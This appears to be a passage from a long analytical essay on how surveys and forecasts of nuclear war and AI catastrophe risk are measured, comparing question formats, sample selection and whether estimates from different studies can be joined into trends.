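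Two other surveys used the same wording as another question from the event. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a 2023 poll of American voters, 70% agreed, and in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, about 40% did. The dates differ, and few of the audience were undergraduates, but people who attend a talk about a book with that title are also likely to be unusually worried already. This is called self-selection, which means that the people who choose to take part differ from those who don't in a way that affects the result.

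Surveys of experts have the same weakness, though less obviously. The 2022 survey of AI researchers, the predecessor of the one by Grace and colleagues, had a response rate of 17%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of all AI researchers would put the risk at 10% or more, and that 24% of these replied, compared with 12% of the rest. The overall response rate would still be 17%, but 57% of the replies would put the risk at 10% or more. The survey's median would then be at least 10%, even though 60% of all researchers put the risk below that. The survey could also understate researchers' concern about AI, because people who find it very dangerous may avoid a career in building it and so never receive the survey.

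Expert panels can be selective too. In the XPT, 42% of the experts had attended effective altruist meetings, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement regard AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity, so the difference in attendance may help explain why the experts gave higher numbers. But people who had studied the risk and become worried for good reasons would also be more likely to go to such meetings, so the figures don't show that the experts were wrong.

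There is less evidence about how much incentives change the answer than there is for any other condition. The XPT's organisers set money aside in 2022 to reward accurate forecasts in 2024, but nobody can reward forecasts about 2100 soon enough to influence the people making them. Respondents who face no penalty for error may choose a number to send a message. Tetlock and colleagues say that people quite commonly shade a forecast to avoid the mistake they find more distasteful. Someone who fears AI would rather sound alarmist than complacent, while someone who works at an AI company may prefer the reverse. To measure the effect of incentives, researchers would have to ask questions that resolve soon, paying some respondents for accuracy and others a flat fee.

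### Does any format have a claim to be the right one?

Answer formats that use phrases instead of numbers hide disagreement, and a scale with nothing between 0 and 10% can't record most views about rare disasters. A percentage box that accepts decimals and a blank for "1 in X" both avoid these faults, yet answers differed between formats much like these by a factor of 600,000 or more.

One way to choose a format is to test several on rare events whose frequency is known. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of roughly 1 in 50,000. So an example can raise an estimate as well as lower it. One guess proves little, but Karger said in 2024 that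 a colleague, Pavel Atanasov, was running a large experiment of this kind, and that answers from the first few hundred people suggested that some formats produced more accurate estimates for rare events than others.

A question format that produces accurate estimates of deaths from stings and lightning may not do the same for extinction. Someone who underestimates deaths from stings is wrong about a recorded statistic, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes. Karger suggested working up to such questions in stages, for example by asking how likely lightning will be to kill someone 50 years from now, which today's rate only partly indicates. A format that did well at every stage would deserve more trust, though its accuracy for an unprecedented event would still be uncertain.

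Averaging the answers from the two formats doesn't resolve the difference either, because the result depends on the type of average. The ordinary mean of 5% and 1 in 15 million is 2.5%, while the geometric mean, which treats a tenfold rise and a tenfold fall as equal, is about 1 in 17,000. Until there is better evidence, a survey on extinction should randomly assign respondents to at least two question formats and publish the results for each.

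The answer format may affect comparisons between risks less than it affects the estimates of each risk. The college graduates' median for extinction from AI was 40% of their median for extinction from all causes when they answered in percentages, and 50% when they answered in odds. Some of that stability may come from people who chose very low numbers for everything, but it suggests that researchers can learn something from a survey about which dangers people consider larger, even when the survey can't establish how large people think any of them is.

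## When separate estimates can be joined into a trend

If researchers asked about extinction in percentages one year and in odds the next, the answers could fall several hundred thousandfold without anyone becoming less worried. A drop that large would make most readers suspicious, but smaller changes of method are easier to miss when someone reads a series of old estimates as a history of nuclear danger.

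A trend in opinion is a change over time in how the same kind of people would answer the same question. A trend in the risk is a change in the danger itself. People can stay calm while the danger grows, as in September 1962, when American intelligence agencies judged a missile deployment in Cuba unlikely ten days after the first missiles had arrived. A change in how someone obtained the numbers can look like either kind of trend. In the Joint Chiefs' survey of 1970, for example, the mean was twice the median. If a researcher had repeated the survey ten years later, received identical answers and reported the mean instead of the median, the risk would have seemed to double.

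Mixing methods is less of a problem for estimating the rough level of risk than for estimating a trend. Rethink Priorities, a research group, combined historical evidence, expert views and forecasts to estimate a yearly chance of about 1.1% for nuclear war and 0.38% for nuclear war between the United States and Russia. If some of those methods run too high and others too low, averaging them partly cancels the errors. In a series arranged by date, the same errors would look like rises and falls in the risk.

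### From 10% a year to 0.1%

ajj's compilation summarises the American government's public estimates from the Cold War in one sentence: 10% a year at the very beginning, 0.5% to 2% in the 1960s and 1970s, and 0.1% in the 1980s. ajj presents these as a range, but anyone who reads them in order will see a hundredfold fall. The footnotes show how little the figures have in common.

| Date | Annual figure | Where it came from |
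|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 10% | A premise in an economist's article on war damage insurance |
| 1962 | 1.05% | Kennedy's remark about the Cuban missile crisis, spread over 38 years |
| Early 1960s to 1970 | 0.5% to 2% | Opinions of staff at RAND and two government bodies |
| 1983 | 0.1% or less | A band in a planning guide |

To get the 1.05%, ajj takes the lower end of Kennedy's range, one in three, and treats it as the whole risk of war between 1953 and 1991. ajj calls this a lower bound, since the risk over the whole period can't be smaller than the risk in one part of it, and notes that Scouras objects to using Kennedy's remark so uncritically. ajj uses the remark again for one of the estimates of present-day risk, but this time takes the upper end, 50%, and spreads it over 70 years, which gives about 1%. The figures for the 1960s and 2022 therefore both rest on Kennedy's recollection of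 one crisis, and they make the risk look steady. If ajj had used one in three both times, the rate would have seemed to fall by almost half, to 0.6%, only because the period was longer.

The 0.1% figure comes from both the planning guide and a 2007 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. According to ajj, the board put the risk at 10 to 100 times lower than an estimated 30% chance of nuclear terrorism in ten years. So part of the support for a figure about the 1980s was written 16 years after the Cold War and was based on an estimate of a different danger.

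Without the insurance premise and the planning band, the series consists of a RAND consensus of 1% in the early 1960s and medians of 0.5% and 1% in 1970, which show no clear fall. Adding the post-Cold War figures that ajj lists doesn't produce one either, since they run from 0.11% to 10%, almost the same range as before. The 0.11% comes from the insurance market Lloyd's and refers to the destruction of every principal city in the United States, Russia and China. The 10% is for years of heightened risk, such as 2017, when the retired admiral James Stavridis was worried about North Korea.

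ajj also offers a comparison that has no such breaks. The United States had 26,008 nuclear warheads in 1970 and 3,750 in 2020, or 14% as many, and ajj treats this and similar ratios for spending and production as the government's implicit judgment of how the risk compares with Cold War levels. Counting warheads in the same way each year gives a consistent series, but it is a series about weapons. A government may cut its arsenal because of a treaty, or because it had more warheads than it could use, without believing that war has become seven times less likely.

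### Four answers on one day

In 1997, Tetlock and colleagues asked 23 non-experts how likely nuclear war was within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. Their average answers were 13%, 18%, 30% and 42%. If four newspapers had each printed one of these answers as an annual rate, in that order and in different decades, the risk would have appeared to fall by more than half.

| Period | Non-experts, annualised | Experts, annualised | An invented group, annualised |
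|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.4% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 25 years | 0.8% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| 50 years | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| 100 years | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

The same people gave all four answers on the same day, so the decline can't reflect a change of opinion. It could be a forecast, if they expected a dangerous decade followed by safer ones. But their averages imply a risk of 0.4% a year for years 11 to 25, then 0.6% until year 50, then 0.4% for the rest of the century, and it is hard to think of a view of the future in which the risk would rise and fall that way.

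Disagreement alone can produce such a decline, as the last column shows. Half of the invented group thinks the risk is a constant 0.1% a year, the other half thinks it is a constant 3%, and everyone compounds correctly. The 3% half puts the total risk at 26% over ten years and 95% over a century. Because that half's estimate can't exceed 100%, the group's average grows more slowly than it would under a single constant risk, and the annualised figure falls by half between the two periods.

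The real non-experts also disagreed widely, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points in their ten-year answers, compared with 5 for the experts. The answer scale moved in steps of 10%, which will also have distorted the answers for short periods. Some forecasters may also have stayed too close to their first answer. On the questions about proliferation and borders, Tetlock and colleagues found that most people who gave at least 10% for five years raised their answers for longer periods by less than compounding required.

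Converting estimates to annual rates does not make them comparable if they cover different periods. Comparing a survey about risk over ten years with a later one about risk over 50 years could show a fall when opinion had stayed the same, or hide a rise.

### A table of expert surveys

In their 2024 study, Williams and colleagues list earlier expert surveys with the annual rate each implies. They offer the list as background and don't claim a trend, but readers may look for one in the column of annual rates. The last row below adds their own survey, with a rate calculated the same way.

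| Survey | Event | Period | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997, 11 experts | Any use of nuclear weapons in combat | 50 years | 0.68% |
| 2005, 79 experts | A nuclear attack | 10 years | 2.2% |
| 2015, 50 experts | A nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War | Until 2030, as listed | 0.45% |
| 2022, 12 experts | Nuclear weapons reduce the population by a tenth | Until 2030 | 0.11% |
| 2024, 110 experts | Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people | Until 2045 | About 0.25% |

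Expert concern seems to triple, fall by 80%, fall by another 75% and then double. These swings follow the severity of the event each question described. A single bomb in a city would have counted in the 2005 question, while the 2015 question required about 80 million deaths and the 2022 question about 800 million. The 2024 question set a lower threshold than the 2022 one. An expert whose views never changed could have given answers that rose and fell in a similar way.

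The list also mixes means and medians. Williams and colleagues label all its figures as medians, but Tetlock and colleagues give the 1997 figures as means. The experts' 29% cannot be a median, because the eleven experts could choose only multiples of 10%, so their median must also be a multiple of 10%. It was probably lower than 29%, since a few high answers usually pull the mean up. If it was 20%, the annual rate for 1997 would be 0.45% instead of 0.68%.

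The 2015 figure comes from a think tank, the Project for Study of the 21st Century (PS21). Williams and colleagues give two conflicting versions of it, neither with the original period. *Is the risk of nuclear war rising* (Apps, 2015), by the think tank's executive director, gives it as 6.8% over 20 years. PS21 (2015) says the experts predicted this "on average", but the number appears to be the midpoint between their mean of about 8.5% and their median of 5%. A median of 5% over 20 years comes to 0.26% a year, a little over half the rate in the table.

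The 2015 poll contains the best evidence against reading the table as a trend. The annual rates fall by four-fifths between 2005 and 2015, yet Apps reports that 60% of the experts polled in 2015 thought the risk of a major nuclear war had risen over the previous decade, and 52% expected it to rise further. People's memories of earlier danger are unreliable, and these experts were thinking of a larger war than the one in the 2005 question. Still, their answers to a direct question about change are better evidence of whether they thought the risk had risen than a comparison with other people's answers about a different event.

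A single survey can provide two starting points for a trend, its mean and its median. A 2005 newspaper article collected by Johns Hopkins APL (2024) reported that the Lugar experts saw a 29% chance of nuclear attack within ten years. That was evidently the mean, since the median was 20%. A reader who compared it with the 29% from 1997 could conclude that opinion had not changed in eight years, although the 2005 figure covered ten years and the 1997 figure covered 50.

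The 2024 study is a much better starting point for a future series than any of these. Its 110 experts gave a median probability of 5% to an event that kills at least 10 million people before 2045, while 41 superforecasters gave 1% and a sample of the American public gave 10%. The typical expert or superforecaster spent nine hours on two questionnaires and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation, whereas the forecasters of 1997 rushed through theirs. Most participants lived in the United States or Western Europe, and very few in East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, so anyone repeating the survey would need to recruit a similar mix.

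They would also have to decide how to handle the fixed end date. If the experts' implied yearly risk stayed constant, their answer to the same question in 2034 would be about 2.7%, because only 11 years would remain. The headline figure would have fallen by almost half without any change in their opinion.

### Following the people who answered twice

In June 1963 and again in January 1964, Gordon and Helmer asked RAND's war panel how probable another major war was, keeping the event, the periods and the method the same. The ten-year median stayed at 10%, but the range that held the middle half of the answers moved clearly downwards, and the 25-year estimates also fell.

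Not everyone answered both times, however, and a change in membership can move a median by itself. If five of nine panellists say 20% and the other four say 5%, the median is 20%. If two of the five who said 20% drop out, the median falls to 5%, though nobody has changed their mind. Gordon and Helmer therefore looked separately at the people who had answered in both months. None had raised their ten-year estimate, and the median reduction was a fifth of the original figure, equivalent to going from 10% to 8%.

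This is good evidence that a small group lowered its estimates. The participation figures in the study's appendix imply that between six and 15 people answered both times. The Delphi method tends to draw answers together, but that would normally raise some low answers as well as lower high ones.

Gordon and Helmer thought the check supported the idea that events during those seven months had made most respondents more hopeful. That is plausible, because the treaty banning most nuclear tests was signed in August 1963. But the panellists had also spent the interval proposing and rating ways to prevent war, which could have made them more hopeful whatever the news. Gordon and Helmer would have needed a second group, which answered in June and January without doing that work in between, to separate the two explanations.

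They were stricter about their population panel, which also answered a question twice. They reported that its membership had changed so much that a comparison was "not very meaningful".

### Polls and the Doomsday Clock

Public polls usually report the share of people who call nuclear war likely, which is not a probability of war. If everyone's estimate rose from 45% to 55%, the share who thought war more likely than not would jump from zero to 100%. Polls are better for tracking the direction of opinion than for measuring the size of a risk.

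Williams and colleagues report that the share of American adults who thought nuclear war "very likely" or "fairly likely" within ten years rose from 34% on 28 February 2022, four days after Russia invaded Ukraine, to 67% in February 2024. The later figure combines 29% who answered "very likely" and 38% who answered "fairly likely". They attribute the polls to Statista and YouGov, but Statista's *How likely do you think we are to get into a nuclear war* (2024) lists YouGov as its source, so both results seem to come from one pollster.

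The 67% is hard to reconcile with YouGov's other results. Williams and colleagues date it to 1–7 February 2024. In a YouGov poll on those same dates, 61% of Americans thought another world war likely within five to ten years, according to Euromaidan Press' *61% of Americans believe in another world war* (2024). That July, 62% of the 36,421 American adults surveyed by YouGov (2024) thought the country likely to enter a major war within ten years. A nuclear war would surely count as a major war, so fewer people should expect a nuclear war than a major war of any kind. Someone may have mixed up two questions, because 68% in the February poll said a future world war would probably involve nuclear weapons. That is a guess, but the 67% needs checking against YouGov's original tables before anyone builds a trend on it.

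A later YouGov poll of 1,148 adults, taken in late October, apparently in 2025, makes the doubling look even less certain. Yeni Şafak's *Nearly half of Americans fear nuclear war within next decade* reports that 46% thought American involvement in a nuclear war within ten years "very" or "somewhat" likely. This suggests a moderate rise from 34% in February 2022, but even that rise is uncertain because respondents may not understand "somewhat likely" and "fairly likely" in quite the same way. In YouGov's own account of the later poll, 65% were worried about experiencing nuclear war personally, so a series that mixed questions about worry with questions about likelihood would show large changes that never happened.

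Adding results from other pollsters creates more apparent movement. Verasight's *Nuclear war within three years seems unlikely to half of Americans* (2024) reported that 32% of respondents in October 2024 thought nuclear war likely. That is much lower than the 67% from February, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Verasight asked about three years instead of ten, and about any nuclear war instead of one involving the United States, and 19% of its respondents chose "don't know".

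It is unclear how much the forecast period affects the public's answers. In April 2022, 61% of Britons told YouGov that a major world conflict was likely within five years, but only 55% said so for ten years and 53% for 20 (YouGov, 2022). Any conflict within five years is also one within 20, so the shares should not fall as the period grows. For nuclear war, YouGov's *Part three nuclear weapons and war* reports nearly equal shares of 27%, 26% and 29%. Many respondents were probably expressing how worried they felt, with little attention to the dates. Mismatched periods may therefore distort a trend in public worry less than a trend in expert forecasts, but converting such answers into annual risks makes no sense.

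The clearest change in any of these polls is in answers to a question about the likely causes of human extinction. YouGov's *Nuclear fears rise among extinction worries* reports that 43% of Britons named nuclear war in January 2022 and 61% did after the invasion of Ukraine. YouGov asked the same question both times, only a short time apart. The other causes barely moved, with climate change going from 42% to 41%, so respondents had not simply become more worried about everything. *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest Threat of Extinction*, by the anti-nuclear campaign group London CND, quotes later YouGov results of just over 50% in 2023 and about two thirds in a subsequent January.

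Cold War polls are difficult to join to these series. In the 1940s, Gallup began asking Americans about another world war, but the period in the question varied from poll to poll. Respondents in 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, also imagined a different war than respondents do today.

The Doomsday Clock goes back almost as far. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine whose founders included scientists from the wartime bomb project, introduced it in 1947 to show how close humanity is to destroying itself. Midnight represents that catastrophe. According to London CND, the magazine's Science and Security Board sets the hands after consulting a group of sponsors that includes nine Nobel laureates.

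The Doomsday Clock does not define the event it warns of or the period it covers, and it has no rule for turning minutes into probabilities. It stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis, at 17 minutes in 1991 and at 90 seconds in 2023. These settings do not show that the danger in 2023 was 11 times as great as in 1991, or that it was greater than in October 1962. Since 2007 the Bulletin has also taken climate change into account, so a later move may not be about nuclear weapons. The Clock records how urgently its keepers wanted to warn the public, though its largest moves, such as the one at the end of the Cold War, do reflect changes that most observers recognised.

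### Tests for joining estimates

Two estimates of the risk of nuclear war or AI catastrophe can be joined into a trend in opinion only if they concern the same event over an equally long period, and the researchers used the same wording, answer scale and statistic. The researchers must also have asked the same people, or drawn new samples in the same way from the same population. Few of the comparisons above meet all these conditions.

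| Comparison | Event and period | Wording and scale | Statistic | People | Trend in opinion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government figures, 1953–1983 | Different | Different | Different | Different | No |
| Expert surveys, 1997–2024 | Different | Different | Mixed | Different | No |
| RAND panel, 1963–1964 | Same | Same | Same | Same, for those who answered twice | Yes, in a small group |
| American polls, 2022 and 2024 | Same | Same question, but the 2024 result is doubtful | Same | Same population | Unclear |
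| British extinction polls, 2022 | Same | Same | Same | Same population | Yes |

When a method has to change, researchers can keep the series comparable by using the old and new methods at the same time, on random halves of one sample, and measuring the gap. If the old question gives 4% and the new one gives 6%, they can multiply later answers by two thirds before comparing them with the earlier ones.

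A correction based on one group's answers to two questions may not fit another group. In the 1997 survey, everybody answered both the ten-year and the 50-year questions. The annual risk implied by the non-experts' ten-year answers was about twice that implied by their 50-year answers, while for the experts it was about three quarters. Applying the non-experts' correction to a survey of experts would therefore make the comparison worse.

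Tests this strict may rule out nearly every comparison with the Cold War, and rough series can still show large shifts. A shift is believable if it is bigger than differences in method could have caused, or if several measures with different faults move together. There is evidence of the second kind for the rise in nuclear fear in early 2022. Besides the British result, The Washington Times (2022) reported an American poll in which 48% saw a greater chance of nuclear war than five years earlier and only 12% saw less. The size of the hundredfold fall in the government figures is not evidence of a trend, because an insurance premise and a planner's upper limit are not two measurements of anyone's opinion.

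A mismatch between two questions can be useful if its direction is clear. In the XPT in 2022, the medians of 88 superforecasters implied about a 0.06% chance a year that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity. The 1% that superforecasters gave in 2024 comes to about 0.05% a year, for an event with a death threshold roughly 80 times lower. If their views had stayed the same, the later figure should have been higher. So superforecasters probably did not become more worried between the two surveys, although the groups may have differed and 1% is a suspiciously round number.

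Estimates that pass every test still show only a trend in opinion. To infer a trend in the risk, we would need reason to think that respondents had learned something about the danger and adjusted their estimates sensibly. The 2024 study allows a partial check, because participants said in advance how certain events would change their estimates. The median participant thought a violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, and the median expert thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double it. If either event happened, researchers could question the same people again and see whether their estimates rose by the predicted amount or by much more, as they might if people were simply alarmed. Researchers still could not check whether doubling or tripling the estimate was the right response.

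## Surveys of AI catastrophe, their comparability and their accuracy so far

Researchers who survey opinion about AI have sometimes repeated their questions, which few people did for nuclear war. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists four rounds of one survey of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 (the round by Grace and colleagues) and 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT in 2022 and now questions a standing panel about AI every month. The dates of some shorter-range forecasts have passed, so we can check how well these people predicted AI progress, but not how well they judged the risk of a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

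### A median that stayed at 5%

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked how likely an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, would be once machines outperform people at every task. The median answer was 5% each time.

These three results nearly pass the tests for a trend in opinion. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical in all three rounds. The population surveyed changed more. The 738 respondents in 2022 had published at two conferences, while the 2023 round covered six venues. The typical researcher seems to have been about as worried in 2023 as in 2016, but so many people answer in round numbers that opinion could have shifted a little without moving the median from 5%.

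The fall in the mean from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023 is weak evidence of declining concern, because a few very high answers or the wider choice of venues could account for it. The 2023 round also asked directly about extinction or permanent disempowerment. The mean was 16.2% with no time limit and 14.4% within 100 years, the figure that *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) quotes. The 14% from 2022 is comparable only with the 9%, which comes from the same question. Comparing it with the 16.2% would suggest a rise, and comparing it with the 14.4% would suggest almost no change.

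According to Grace and colleagues, over the same year the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of surpassing people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, but their median estimate of the risk did not rise.

Extending the series further back would make concern falsely appear to collapse, because the earlier survey measured a broader set of outcomes. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported that experts saw about a one in three chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome, while AI Impacts' 5% covers only extremely bad ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* gives more comparable figures from the older survey, in which philosophers of AI and others in speculative fields put the chance of existential catastrophe at about 20%, and technical researchers put it at about 7%. The same post misreports AI Impacts' 2016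 survey, stating that 5% of the experts predicted an extremely catastrophic outcome, when in fact the median respondent gave such an outcome a 5% probability. If 5% of a group were certain of disaster and everyone else saw no risk, the median would be zero.

Critics object more to the surveys' subject than to their arithmetic. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that speculative scenarios distract people from present harms such as discrimination. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that let researchers state their concerns in their own words. After reading thousands of answers, the team concluded that human extinction was not what worried the researchers. This finding is compatible with the 5% median, because a researcher may consider extinction a real possibility when asked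 about it yet never bring it up unprompted. The median therefore doesn't measure how much time researchers spend worrying about extinction.

### The tournament of 2022

The XPT's organisers wanted more considered answers than a quick survey provides. From June to October 2022, participants made forecasts on their own, then revised them in teams and wrote out their reasons. Hadshar, who analysed the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives these medians:

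| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |

There were 88 superforecasters but only about 30 AI experts, so a few different recruits could have moved the experts' medians noticeably.

The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, about twice their figure for AI. But they gave nuclear weapons a 0.074% chance of causing human extinction, about a fifth of their figure for AI.

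For questions about dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Each forecaster also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who came closest got the best scores. People who did well at this tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of the AI experts, only five people, had a median of 0.24% for extinction, compared with 3% for all the AI experts.

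The superforecasters' better performance at reciprocal scoring is not a good reason to adopt their lower figures. They beat the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups predicted the experts about equally well. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have often discussed forecasts with each other. Nobody has shown that people who are better at predicting their peers' forecasts are also better at judging the danger of AI over several decades.

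### A panel that answers again

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in June 2025 and published its first results that November. For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the institute surveyed 277 experts (including 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. That is careful for a survey but quick compared with the XPT, which took months.

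In the ninth round, in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute used the XPT's definition of a catastrophe but asked panellists to assume either slow or rapid AI progress by 2030. AI is only a capable assistant in the slow scenario, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table compares the two projects' medians for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity.

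| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Your overall estimate of a risk can't be higher than your estimate for the scenario you find most dangerous. If nearly all of LEAP's experts consider rapid progress the most dangerous scenario, their overall median for 2100 must be 10% or less, below the XPT's 12%. This difference could easily come from who answered rather than from a fall in concern. The XPT's figure comes from 30 AI specialists, in a tournament whose experts often had links to effective altruism, whereas LEAP's panel includes many economists and policy researchers.

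LEAP has tracked the same people's answers over time on one question, how much AI will matter by 2040. Panellists answered on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. This is good evidence of a modest change in opinion, but not of greater concern about catastrophe, because a technology can matter enormously without killing anyone.

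None of these comparisons shows that experts have become more or less worried about an AI catastrophe. LEAP could show such a change if the institute asks the same people the ninth-round questions again. It would also have to keep the scenario descriptions the same, because the answers for 2100 differ fivefold between slow and rapid progress.

The Forecasting Research Institute would also have to describe the results exactly. In its first round, it asked panellists to predict how the panel would later judge the speed of AI progress. *Introducing LEAP* at first reported the 23% answer for "rapid" as if it were the probability of rapid progress, and the institute corrected the text after readers pointed this out. Anyone who compared the 23% from the early version with a later probability would be comparing two different quantities.

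### More than a million deaths, or more than fifty

Two expert surveys published in 2026 seem to disagree sharply about the next five years. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, MIT's summary of a survey of 272 experts, lists 18 of 24 types of AI risk as having at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe on current trends. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. In the other survey, LEAP, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The experts gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it came at all, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031.

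LEAP's threshold of 50 deaths is lower than the other study's million, so its probability should be higher. Overlap between the risks may explain much of the gap. A single cyberattack could count as a misuse of AI, a security failure and a loss of control, and if all 18 risks were the same event, their combined probability could be as low as 10%. *Preprint warns of catastrophic AI risks if no action is taken* reports that the study also counted a global collapse of democracy and civil rights as a catastrophe, which LEAP's question did not. It also reports that only five of the 24 risks stayed above 10% when the experts assumed pragmatic efforts to reduce them.

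A newspaper could truthfully report in the same year that experts put the risk of AI catastrophe above 10% within five years, and that they put it at 0.08% by 2030. The 0.08% figure is LEAP's, for the death of a tenth of humanity under slow progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This result is even less comparable with the other two because it is about policy, and a researcher could favour that policy whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%.

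### Lists of personal estimates

In September 2026 a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) counted more than 110 million views of the post and described the public's alarm at learning that AI researchers routinely give odds on human extinction. Colleagues added figures of their own, which *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects:

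| Person | Estimate | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Ten years | None stated |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | None stated | None stated |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |

Hubinger's figure is equivalent to at least 1% a year and Williams's to 33% a year, while Irving's can't be converted to an annual rate. If Williams thought regulation likely, his overall estimate could be far below 70%.

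Longer lists have the same defects and are easier to mistake for a survey. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives figures for 11 well-known people, from less than 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that "doom" can mean extinction, disempowerment or some other existential catastrophe. It lists Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%, but *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), published a month later, lists him at 50%. Both reports could be fair if one figure is his own impression and the other allows for the opinions of people who disagree with him.

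The choice of estimate for Hinton can greatly change a summary of such a list. The median of the 11 estimates is 20%, using the midpoint of each range. Replacing only Hinton's 10–20% with 50% raises the median to 46%. Someone comparing the two versions could wrongly conclude that expert concern had more than doubled in a month.

These lists therefore meet none of the requirements for measuring a trend. The estimates cover different events and periods, each person chose their own wording, and people are usually listed because their estimate attracted attention. A researcher who considers the risk negligible has little reason to announce it and will probably not make the news. Tracking one person's answers to the same question over time works better. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* does this for forecasts of when AI will reach roughly human ability. Daniel Kokotajlo and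 Eli Lifland, for example, moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. These changes show how two people revised their views but are not evidence about experts in general.

### Forecasts old enough to score

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants assigned in 2022 to the AI results that later occurred.

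| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Each of the four results was between two and four times as likely on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters'. Language models became better at reading, mathematics and exams for largely the same reasons, so these ratios can't simply be multiplied together, which would give about 65. The four results are closer to a single result that was two to four times as likely on the experts' figures.

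Participants were too optimistic about climate technology, so their errors did not all come from expecting too little change. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Typical individuals in both groups did no better than a rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the existing trend.

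The tournament's track record gives no clear reason to prefer either the experts' 3% estimate of extinction or the lower estimate of 0.38%. The experts had understood AI progress better, but when the institute compared individuals, the correlations between short-run accuracy and worry about long-run risks were all close to zero. The 38 questions covered many subjects besides AI, so insight into AI could still help in judging its risks.

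Forecasters kept underestimating AI progress after the XPT. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), a writer on AI and member of LEAP's panel, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts had also underestimated it, and that the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most, but he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% that September.

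The largest miss was also in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 round, over 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In 2025, LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these problems in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027.

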